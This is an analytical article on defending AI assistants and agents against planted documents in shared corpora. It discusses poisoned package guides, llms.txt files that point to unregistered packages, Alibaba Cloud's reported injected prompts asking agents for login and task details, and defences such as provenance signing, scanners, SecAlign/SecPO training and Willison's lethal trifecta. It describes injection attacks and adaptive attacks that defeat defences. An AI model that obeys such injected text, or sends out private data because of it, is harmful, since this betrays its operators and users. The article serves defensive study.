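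These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Shmueli's prompt told the assistant to follow the documentation's setup steps, and he makes a competing product. He also served the guides from his own computer instead of submitting them, so the test doesn't show whether a maintainer would have accepted them.

Shmueli also told the assistant which guide to fetch. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tested whether a search would also retrieve planted documentation when the attacker didn't know the exact question. The models recommended the attacker's package in more than half of trials for popular charting libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn. Some attacks worked when planted documents made up only 0.01% of the database. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are old by late 2026 standards.

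The same paper shows why an attacker would use documentation. When Ye and colleagues asked for a machine-learning package 100 times without supplying any documents, DeepSeek-V3 named the same popular library every time and GPT-4o did so 98 times. An assistant is therefore unlikely to recommend an unknown malicious package until a document mentions it. The paper assumes that programmers then install and run what the assistant suggests without checking, which overstates the threat to careful teams.

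Companies also publish documentation for AI systems on their own websites, in a file named llms.txt. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 firms and large technology companies. On 120 sites, these files pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published test packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more machines followed. According to the researchers' records, coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, were involved in the installations.

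This resembles buying an expired domain, except that the attacker takes over something the page mentions and leaves the page alone, so comparing the file with its approved version would reveal no change. Someone would have to check that each package and domain the file names exists and belongs to the right owner, and repeat the check later.

It is unclear how many AI systems read these files. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) notes that Google's John Mueller said in June 2025 that no AI system was using llms.txt, and it cites an analysis of server logs in which AI crawlers barely requested the file. But the installations show that some coding agents were acting on such files by 2026, perhaps because an agent setting up a product looks for instructions that a general crawler ignores. Site owners may not be reading the files either. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt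 Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of them and found that a plugin had produced two thirds.

### Alibaba Cloud's messages to visiting agents

In all these cases, an outsider exploits a supplier that means no harm, but a supplier can also inject instructions itself. In December 2026, customers of Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud computing provider, learned that the company had been sending instructions to their AI agents. A developer using its official command-line tool for ordinary account queries began getting long blocks of English text instead of the usual answers. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text contained instructions for the agent to send back the computer's login name, an email address, the location of the project's code, the agent's task and the instructions it was working under.

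The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that anyone's agent did. He checked whether somebody had tampered with his connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. The text also appeared when he used a different program, if it identified itself exactly as the official tool. These checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's servers, but they come from one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result.

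Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it sent the messages. It said that frequent calls from an AI agent had triggered its abuse protection, which blocked the requests and asked for details of the agent's environment. According to IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a Chinese news report, the company said the information was only for security, to help it identify malicious attacks more accurately. It promised to take such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop delivering them as prompts.

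The explanation is incomplete, because the developer also got the text in reply to a single request. His account may have been flagged after an earlier hour of heavy use, but neither he nor the company has established that. The requests in the text also went well beyond what a provider needs to limit traffic, since an agent's instructions can contain its operator's confidential information.

The text arrived as a live reply and not through an index, but an assistant that saves such replies to a shared corpus would have correctly stored it under Alibaba Cloud's name. It would have passed a check for forged or altered text, so a company would have had to examine the instructions in the text, even though it came from a supplier the company already trusted to run its servers.

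## The first view: control what enters the corpus

People who hold the first view would check text from uploads, crawlers and suppliers before it reaches the index. They treat the corpus as a software supply chain, where nothing ships until someone has verified its origin. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) compares a planted document to the malicious code that intruders inserted into SolarWinds' software before customers installed it. The software industry responded with provenance verification, which uses signed records to show who made each component and whether anyone has changed it since.

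Anyone who can write to the corpus can influence every reader, so on this view companies should treat write access like an administrator password, granting it sparingly, logging its use and reviewing it. A company that rents its model can't retrain it but can decide who may add documents. An intake check runs once per file, whereas the planted hotel passage in the earlier example entered 2,400 prompts, each of which would have needed its own check. Intake control applies to false statements as well as injected instructions.

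### What OWASP and the security agencies advise

OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its latest list for language model applications in August. Supply chain risks rank fourth, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. In SC Media's summary, the supply chain entry covers third-party models, training data and other model components, so it fits a company's own documents only loosely. The poisoning entry fits better because, according to *資料投毒與知識庫污染* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese practitioner's guide to the subject, it covers ingestion, transformation and storage as well as training.

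One planted document can fall under several entries. Eric classifies how the document got in and stayed as poisoning, its effect on the model's task as prompt injection, and any manipulation of search rankings or the separation between customers as a vector weakness. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, notes that the vector entry's scope hasn't changed since the previous edition. That edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, names insiders and unverified data providers as sources of poisoned data and recommends strict partitions between datasets.

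*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and foreign partners, covers data used to operate AI systems as well as to train them. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the guidance's three areas of risk as the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. The first of the guidance's ten steps is to verify data sources. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, identifies the main audience as government agencies and private operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance offers carefully considered advice from people who defend large systems, but it doesn't measure how many planted documents the recommended controls would stop.

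### Logins, quarantine and hidden text

The supplier has to log in to the portal before uploading its PDF. Authenticating contributors stops anonymous uploads and attaches a name to every later record. The company can also tie accounts to subjects, so that the hotel supplier may publish on room bookings while only the finance department may publish on expense claims. Eric's list of common failures includes jointly edited documents with permissions so broad that an outside collaborator can change official policy. The main drawback of restricting accounts is inconvenience, since a warehouse worker who spots an error in the travel guide has to ask finance to correct it. Logins don't stop an attacker who uses a stolen account, and they don't apply to crawled pages, whose writers have no account with the company.

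The next control is quarantine, which holds a new file outside the live index until the other checks finish. This also delays urgent files, such as a notice that a hotel has closed. Holding a file achieves little unless someone or something inspects it during the hold, and the hold has to apply to every version. Eric built a test around a refund policy that gave customers 30 days, which its owner had published with approval. An outside editor then changed the period to 180 days without review. Eric deliberately had the indexing step ignore review status, and the search returned the false version in all five runs. That result was nearly certain because the store held only one policy, so the test illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how often companies make it.

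While the PDF waits, software can compare what a person would see with what the extractor produces. One method displays each page, reads the image with character recognition and looks for text that appears only in the extracted version. Patil uses a cheaper measure:

δ = 1 − (length of cleaned text / length of original text)

Cleaning removes hidden layers and invisible characters. Patil's design flags a file when δ exceeds 0.05, blocks it above 0.20, and takes about 5 milliseconds per document. The check addresses a real weakness. Patil cites the PhantomText attack, which used invisible text and succeeded 74.4% of the time across five RAG frameworks.

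A percentage is a poor test for long files, however, because one hidden sentence is far less than 5% of a twelve-page PDF. The operator can avoid the problem by indexing only the cleaned text, which keeps the hidden sentence from the model even if the test misses it. Patil's implementation notes mention only removing zero-width characters, so his results may not apply to other ways of hiding text. Any comparison also flags legitimate speaker notes and image descriptions, and it misses instructions in plain view.

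### Scanners and their false alarms

An instruction scanner reads the extracted text and estimates whether some of it is addressed to an AI system. It can catch familiar wording with little computation per file. Scanning is harder in a company corpus because procedures consist largely of instructions. A travel guide should contain sentences like "Email the receipt to finance before Friday", and a security training manual may quote real attacks.

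Researchers have rarely measured how well scanners work at this point in the pipeline. Xu and colleagues place four defence papers at the corpus stage. Two deal with provenance and access, and two with tracing a bad answer back to its source. Because none covers scanners, the available error rates come from related tasks.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a three-layer chatbot defence on 5,080 samples with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. It cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. The best single layer cut attack success only to 38.6%. One layer classifies what users type, another ranks retrieved text below the operator's instructions, and a third checks the model's answers. The false positive rate is for all three layers together, so a scanner reading supplier PDFs could have a higher or lower one.

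*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by She and colleagues that adding harmless retrieved documents reversed the verdict of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, in roughly 8 to 11% of cases. Llama Guard detects harmful content in general, so this isn't an error rate for detecting injections either. But the finding suggests that a detector's accuracy on short, isolated texts is a poor predictor of its accuracy among ordinary documents.

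Even a good scanner has trouble when planted files are rare. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 files, one of them planted, and the scanner catches 90% of planted files and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Then

share of alarms that are real = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.01 × 99,999) ≈ 0.09%

Staff would have to review about 1,000 false alarms, with a 90% chance that the planted file is among the flagged files. At five minutes each, the false alarms would take 83 hours to read. A false alarm rate of 4.8% would raise that to 4,800 false alarms and 400 hours. Improving the catch rate to 100% would barely change these figures, because nearly all the work comes from reading legitimate files.

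The calculation also assumes one verdict per file, but software splits the supplier's PDF into thirty passages. If the scanner judges each passage separately, with a 1% false alarm rate and independent errors, an honest file of that length has a 26% chance of setting off at least one alarm (1 − 0.99³⁰). A vendor's quoted rate of 1% may therefore correspond to a much higher false alarm rate per file.

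Knowing where files came from makes the scanner more useful. If 2,000 of the 100,000 files came from outsiders and the planted one is among them, scanning only those files produces about 20 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 23 is real. Two people could review the alarms in an hour. This approach depends on the company having recorded each file's origin correctly, and it leaves staff uploads unscanned.

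An attacker who can guess which scanner a company uses can rewrite a document until it passes. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) calls any single checkpoint a single point of failure for this reason. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protection research, finds that attackers routinely defeat apparently successful defences by adapting to them. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of old attacks is therefore best read as an upper limit on the rate against such attackers.

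### Human review, trust tiers and pinned pages

A person who knows the subject can catch errors that a scanner can't. Somebody in finance would notice that the supplier's PDF gives the wrong deadline for hotel claims. The company can't have people read everything, so it might reserve review for documents about payments, legal deadlines, safety and login procedures. As an invented example, if it receives 300 new or changed documents a day, 5% of them touch those subjects and each takes ten minutes, review would take two and a half hours a day. The actual time depends on how often policies change.

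Review fails if the document never reaches the right person. A paragraph about refunds in a file labelled "room bookings" may go to a travel coordinator who has no reason to question it. Eric describes a worse case, in which reviewers check only the file format and ignore the content, the author and where the document applies. Some false claims would also get past any reviewer in the company. For example, the refund address from the hotel group's forum looks plausible to anyone outside the hotel group.

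The company can let in documents it hasn't fully checked but give them less influence. Patil assigns each source a trust weight, shown here with possible equivalents in the hypothetical company.

| Tier | Patil's examples | Weight | In the hypothetical company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Federal regulations and statutes | 1.0 | Finance handbook |
| Official | Agency publications | 0.8 | Other departments' guides |
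| Institutional | Audit reports, memos between agencies | 0.6 | Staff wiki |
| Public | Public comments | 0.3 | Supplier uploads, crawled pages |
| Unknown | Unsigned or old content | 0.1 | Files with no recorded author |

The search then multiplies similarity by a power of the weight:

adjusted score = Sim(Q, T) × τ^α

where τ is the trust weight and α sets how much trust matters. Suppose a mediocre handbook passage has a similarity of 0.5 to the employee's question and the supplier's planted passage has 0.9. With α at 1, the value in Patil's main test, the handbook wins by 0.5 to 0.27. The supplier's honest advice on booking rooms would lose in the same way, even to a handbook passage that barely answers the question. With α at 0.1, the supplier's passage wins by 0.80 to 0.5, and the weighting has done almost nothing. No setting can demote the planted passage and spare the honest one, since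 both carry the same label.

Separate indexes are a stricter version. The assistant searches the company's own documents first, turns to the outside index only when they contain nothing useful, and labels whatever it finds there. Patil's design similarly sets a minimum weight of 0.6 for financial questions, which would keep supplier uploads out of every answer about hotel bills. Someone has to decide which index each source belongs in, and the assistant loses some useful answers. Questions about subjects that no employee has written about still go to the outside index, where an attacker has the least competition. A planted document that gets into the trusted index also benefits from everyone's confidence in that index.

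For pages the crawler collects, the company can pin a copy, meaning that the assistant uses the approved version until someone approves a newer one. This keeps out later edits to the page, including any made by a new owner of the domain. However, the copy becomes outdated when the supplier updates its room rates, unless a reviewer checks and approves the new version each time. Anything false on the page at approval also stays in the copy.

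Pinning helps with internal documents too. Patil had an insider replace 20 existing passages with copies that each had one number changed. His full defence detected none of the changes, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. The content checks examined only new documents, and the altered passages were almost identical to the originals (mean similarity 0.9964), but a stored hash would have exposed every change.

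### Signed provenance

A digital signature ties these records to the document. In Patil's scheme, each file carries a hash of its cleaned text, the source's name and trust tier, the time, the signing key's ID and a signature over the hash, source and time. The intake software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. It rejects a file if the signature is missing or forged, or if the text has changed since signing. Patil estimates that the scheme adds about 6 milliseconds and 384 bytes per document, or ten minutes and 37 megabytes for 100,000 documents.

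The computation takes less effort than issuing keys, replacing lost ones and persuading suppliers to sign. Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no infrastructure for signing, although the US Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register. He suggests starting with weaker evidence, such as a verified web address or a stored hash, and capping the trust weight accordingly.

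His test used 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. These are the attack success rates:

| Attacker | No defence | Signature checks only | Content checks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Attacker hiding text in a file | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
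| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

The results in the middle column are close to what we would expect, since a signature requirement by definition keeps out only people without keys.

The last column deserves more suspicion. Patil's content checks compare each new document with trusted ones on the same subject and flag it if it is similar but not nearly identical, if too few other documents resemble it, or if it lies far from the average for its topic. Embeddings capture subject matter better than agreement, so a genuine update to the expenses policy could also be flagged as similar but not identical. Patil reports no false alarms, but his margin of error matches 200 trials, the number of questions, so he seems to have counted the questions the checks disturbed. A company would want to know how many legitimate new documents the checks hold up.

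Other features of the test also favour the defence. The attacks were weak, succeeding at most 13% of the time without any protection, while Zou and colleagues reported rates of over 90%. Patil simulated the signatures and wrote his own versions of the rival defences. The content checks also assume that the existing corpus is clean. When he planted false documents in 5% of it beforehand, the attack success rate rose to 5.7%, and at 10% it reached 12.9%. A company that adds such checks to an existing corpus would need to audit its old files first.

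Patil also offers a mathematical guarantee for attackers who can't forge signatures:

attack success rate ≤ (1 − p) × rate without the defence

where p is the share of documents with valid signatures. If every document must have one, the right side is zero and the claim holds. For a partly signed corpus, the proof assumes that an attacker's success shrinks in line with the unsigned share. But attackers choose their subject. If 99% of the company's files are signed and the hotel supplier can still add an unsigned one, that single file can rank first for hotel bills, and the other 99% are no protection for employees who ask about them. Most of the benefit of signatures comes from refusing unsigned files altogether, at least for the subjects that matter.

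### Plausible falsehoods and trusted insiders

Critics of this view point out that a well-written false statement contains nothing to scan for. Xu and colleagues find a similar gap in the research, where recent attacks use fluent text that fits its surroundings, but many filters, most of which run after retrieval, are still designed to detect text that stands out. An insider such as Eve, the saleswoman in *ConfusedPilot*, also has a valid login, a legitimate reason to upload and a genuine signature, so every control that checks who sent the file correctly identifies her and lets it in.

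Defenders of intake control can concede this and still argue that the controls reduce the number of people who could try. Suppose 2,300 employees, suppliers and other contributors can write about expenses, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of planting something or losing an account to someone who does. The company should expect 0.23 incidents a year. If only twelve people in finance can write on the subject, the figure falls to 0.0012. This estimate fits careless or opportunistic attacks. A determined attacker would target those twelve accounts, so the company would have to protect them much better than the rest.

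The other part of the reply is that good records make cleanup faster. Eric lists what a system should be able to show about any document: who wrote it, who reviewed it, which version is valid, what the software derived from it, how to revoke it and whether the revocation is complete. A company that discovers one false deadline can then find everything else from the same account and start removing it the same day, instead of searching for wording it may not recognise.

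Records don't prevent the first wrong answers, a point that Patil's formula for insider attacks obscures. He defines the effective defence as

D + (1 − D) × F

where D is the chance of detecting the document by its content and F is the chance of identifying the culprit afterwards from the records. If D is 50% and F is 90%, the formula gives 95%, although half of the planted documents still reached the index. Identifying Eve may deter the next saleswoman and shorten the search for her other files, but the director who asked about fleece jackets has already read the false figures. Deterrence is weaker still against someone using a stolen account, since the records lead to its owner.

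## The second view: teach the model to treat documents as data

Supporters of the second view expect some hostile text to reach any corpus, and they think the fault lies in how the model handles it. They want the model to read instructions in a document without following them, as a translator can translate a ransom note without paying the ransom. Such a model would resist hostile text in the hotel supplier's uploads, the crawled forum pages and every other company's corpus. Nobody would have to sign files or delay legitimate ones for review, and a company that rents its model would get the protection with the next version.

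They can also cite a precedent from telephone engineering. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, recall that early payphones sent control signals down the same line as callers' voices, so people could get free calls by playing the right tone, which a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce. Engineers fixed this by separating the signals from the speech. Language models still receive instructions and documents together in one input.

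### Marking retrieved text

The cheapest remedy leaves the model as it is. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe a method that changes how the retrieved text looks. Software alters each document before it enters the prompt, and the system prompt tells the model to recognise the altered text and take no instructions from it. The Microsoft researchers tried three alterations:

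- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so every part of the supplier's PDF would carry a mark and the employee's question would carry none.
- Encoding rewrites the document in a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

They tested these on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with one keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, a plain warning in the system prompt barely helped and delimiters halved the attack success rate. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. In question answering, which is closer to what the company's assistant does, the attack success rate with datamarking was 8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% for GPT-4. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 could mostly handle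 the encoded text.

The scoring favoured the defence, because a reply that summarised the document and also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters, because an attacker who learns them can imitate them, and suggest choosing a new mark for every request. An attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing a mark of k symbols drawn from a set of N. For five symbols from a set of 30, the chance is about 1 in 24 million.

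Hines and colleagues admitted that they didn't know why spotlighting worked. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it works mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger the model, so the model is less likely to treat them as commands. If that is right, the marks garble the attack while leaving the rest readable, but do little to teach the model where a text came from. An attack that survives the garbling could still succeed.

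### Ranking the sources of instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the sources of its instructions. The operator's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier output, and finally text from tools, such as search results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore it if it doesn't. For example, a car salesman bot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar.

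The researchers trained the model on examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at the top rank. For conflicting ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They also trained a second model to insert misleading instructions into search results, then trained the first to answer as if those instructions weren't there.

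Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including injections returned by tools other than a browser. The model also more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues thought powerful attacks would probably still work.

These results are dated, and later work has refined the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and considers how severe a violation is. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) produces its training answers by running small programs, so the correct response to each conflict is known exactly.

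Finer ranks leave open what a model should do with useful instructions in a document. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing. That suits a help assistant that only explains how to book a room, but not an agent that an employee has asked to follow the supplier's guide and make the booking. *RAISED* (2026) sets agents the harder goal of resisting hostile instructions while still acting on relevant guidance in the same material. Too much caution can also do harm, since *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) finds that a single refusal can end a task of many steps.

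### Training on obeyed and ignored injections

StruQ takes the telephone engineers' approach more literally. The application sends the operator's instruction and the document separately. Software deletes any reserved separators from the document, then uses those separators to join the two. The researchers trained models on ordinary examples and on examples where the document contained an extra instruction and the correct answer did not follow it. Handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. An automated attack that used access to the model's internals to search for effective wording still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%.

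Sizhe Chen of UC Berkeley, StruQ's lead author, also led the three papers that developed the method further. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argued that StruQ showed the model only the right answer. A language model can give so many possible replies that making one more likely does little to suppress another. SecAlign therefore trains the model on pairs of wanted and unwanted answers. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data describes its task, checking whether a number is prime, but ends with a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The wanted answer is the function, and the unwanted answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Software can build such pairs from any public collection of instructions and answers, without human labelling.

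Training then minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] )

where x is the prompt with the injection in it, y_w is the wanted answer and y_l the unwanted one. π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as the wanted answer gains on the unwanted one. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the strongest attack in the study succeeded 45% of the time against StruQ and 8% against SecAlign.

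According to the first reports, this protection barely reduced the model's usefulness. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested both methods and found some loss. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) then found a large loss in agents, and traced part of it to SecAlign's practice injections, which always came at the end of the data. The model had therefore learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In one test, a user asked an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the agent returned nothing because the user's request was the last instruction in the prompt. Placing about half the practice injections at the start of the data raised the share of completed tasks on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, from 15.5% to 84.5%.

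*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses two further faults. First, the loss above penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour on prompts that contain injections, even though the training is meant to remove that behaviour. SecPO instead compares the model's answers with its earlier answers to the same prompts without the injections. Second, the practice attacks were too easy, so SecPO uses an attacking model to rewrite each one up to 240 times and trains on the most effective version.

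### Results from 2026

Research in 2025 found that published defences fared much worse against attackers who adapt to them, and Asokan (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, describes near-zero attack success rates that don't hold up in such tests. Developers have since trained models against adapting attackers. At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini against attacks that another system kept generating during training. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The average covers conflicts between instructions in general, including users' attempts to get round the rules, so the remaining 5.9% isn't the failure rate for planted documents. The model also reached the top of an internal test of injections against agents, but those attacks were fixed in advance,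 and earlier defences did well on fixed attacks too.

The SecPO paper has the more informative figures. Qwen3.6-27B is an open model, and DTaP is a collection of agent tasks with prewritten injections.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B without defence training | AgentDojo | Up to 800 per task | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | AgentDojo | Up to 800 per task | 78.8% |
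| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | AgentDojo | Up to 800 per task | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | DTaP | Fixed injections | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | DTaP | Fixed injections | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | DTaP | Fixed injections | 8.1% |

Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 2.2% of the time. When the attacker could try again, the success rate rose to 78.8%, nearly as high as with no defence training. SecPO's rate of 8.8% is a real improvement, and the model completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. However, the attacker succeeded on seven of only 80 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%.

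The DTaP figures don't reliably rank the models, because each one ran in different agent software. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 themselves and took the Claude figure from the benchmark's paper. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

One DTaP result is directly relevant to shared corpora, where a planted document usually concerns the same subject as the question. In 481 cases, the injection was close to the user's task, such as asking for a wrong but plausible diagnosis when the user had asked for a diagnosis. SecPO's rate rose to 12.3% in these cases, compared with 55.1% for Meta-SecAlign.

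In all of these agent tests, the model read material that already contained the injected text, so the figures measure only the generation condition. The SecPO tests also assume that the application correctly labels untrusted text. Software can automatically label search results as data, but correct labeling is harder once an assistant has copied a planted sentence somewhere trusted, as happened when Shmueli's fake package got into a project's standing instructions.

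### One document, a thousand readings

Even a much lower rate leaves a problem when many people's questions retrieve the same document. If each reading has a probability p of success and the readings are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n readings = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.5% and there are 1,000 readings, the chance of any success is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%, and the attacker should expect five successes. The hotel passage in the earlier example entered 2,400 prompts, which would give about twelve. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 readings below 5%, the rate per reading would have to be under about 1 in 20,000.

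How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. Cutting the number of misleading answers about hotel bills from 1,200 to twelve is a large gain, and the twelve that remain are just a nuisance. But an attacker trying to steal a password may need to succeed only once.

The readings aren't always independent. Operators can set a model to always choose its most likely wording, as Ahmed and colleagues did in their chatbot tests. If 1,000 employees then type the same question and the search returns the same five passages, the model will give nearly the same answer to all of them, and the thousand readings amount to one trial. In the extreme case, 0.5% of planted documents work on every reading and the rest never do. A single document then has a 0.5% chance of working at all, but if it works, it affects all 1,000 answers. The average is still five bad answers per 1,000 readings.

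A real corpus falls somewhere between these cases. Employees phrase questions differently, and the other passages in the prompt change as people add files. A malicious document that failed against one version of the model may also succeed against the next.

An attacker who can use the assistant, such as an employee like Eve, could also try many wordings and plant only the one that worked, which could then succeed on far more than 0.5% of later readings. The tests with 800 attempts are closer to this situation than the fixed tests, but each attempt used a different wording, so the results don't show how reliably a successful wording would work again.

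### False statements are data

SecPO's security goal also shows what this kind of training can't do. In simplified form, it is

π(answer | text with the injection) = π(answer | same text without the injection)

The researchers can train towards this because they inserted the injection themselves and know what to take out. Nobody has marked the deadline for claims in the supplier's PDF as false. If the researchers trained the model to give the same answer whether or not a factual statement was present, it would ignore the false deadline, but it would also ignore the supplier's new room rates. The company would then have no reason to connect the model to documents.

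The rankings have the same gap. The scheme that Ahmed and colleagues tested lets retrieved text supply facts, so a false deadline in that text doesn't break its rules.

Such training can still defeat false statements that depend on an instruction, as Eve's sales figures did. But the boundary between instructions and facts is blurred. A sentence saying that one policy replaces last year's version is a factual statement, and an assistant that ignored it would give employees out-of-date answers.

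## The third view: assume a planted document gets through and limit its effects

Supporters of the third view expect that a planted document will sometimes pass the intake checks and that the model will sometimes follow the instructions in it. They design the assistant so that little harm results when both happen. Similarly, a shop that keeps little cash in the till limits its loss from theft, whether or not anyone recognises the thief.

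### Why a complete fix may never come

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against relying on an eventual repair for prompt injection as good as the one database programmers found for SQL injection. NIST's comparison of the two attacks suggests that such a repair will come. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, explains that the database repair works because a database engine treats commands and data differently. A programmer can set the command first and supply the visitor's text separately, and the engine will never run that text as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, so detectors, training and marking try to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated.

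David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce how often it gets confused and limit what it can do when that happens. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

Test results also support this view. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that several newer ones have since replaced. In coding tasks, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate with a hundred would have been 99%, so the model did consistently resist some attackers, but too few for a company to trust it with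 passwords.

None of this proves that a reliable model is impossible. David C describes how current models work and says only that a full fix may never come. But the third view assumes only that some failures will remain. Even rare failures add up when models read a shared corpus thousands of times.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three things that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

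- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally, such as requesting a web page, loading an image or showing a link for the user to click

Removing any one of them blocks the theft. Without private data, the model may obey the instruction in the hotel supplier's PDF, but it has nothing worth sending. Without untrusted content, the assistant can read salaries and send emails, but no attacker's instruction reaches it. Without a way to send data out, the model may put the salaries in its answer, but only the payroll clerk, who could already read them, sees that answer.

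*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives this a mathematical form. It compares an agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. One example agent knows a user's account number and summarises emails. It is secure with only the inbox or only a tool for fetching web pages, but it leaks with both. A company that reviews each tool separately could therefore approve both and miss the leak.

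The hypothetical company can't remove untrusted content, because it built the assistant partly to use suppliers' documents. It can keep private data out of some answers. Blocking outbound channels limits a help assistant least, since it mostly needs to display text, and Willison notes that vendors fixed most reported leaks this way. But the injected instruction still works after such a fix, and the ReLeak attacks on Copilot showed that new features can create new ways to send data out. A shared document store may also be one of those ways. If the assistant can save a page that the supplier is allowed to read, it can put the salaries there without sending anything to an outside address.

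### Separating decisions from reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend agents for specific jobs, designed so that untrusted text can't set off a consequential action once the agent has read it. They describe six patterns:

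| Pattern | How it works | What a planted document can still do | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the model | Any request that the list doesn't cover |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything | Change the content of a planned message | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds |
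| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Distort the result for that document | Tasks that don't divide by document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads but has no tools | Corrupt what the reading model returns | Tasks that take their instructions from a document |
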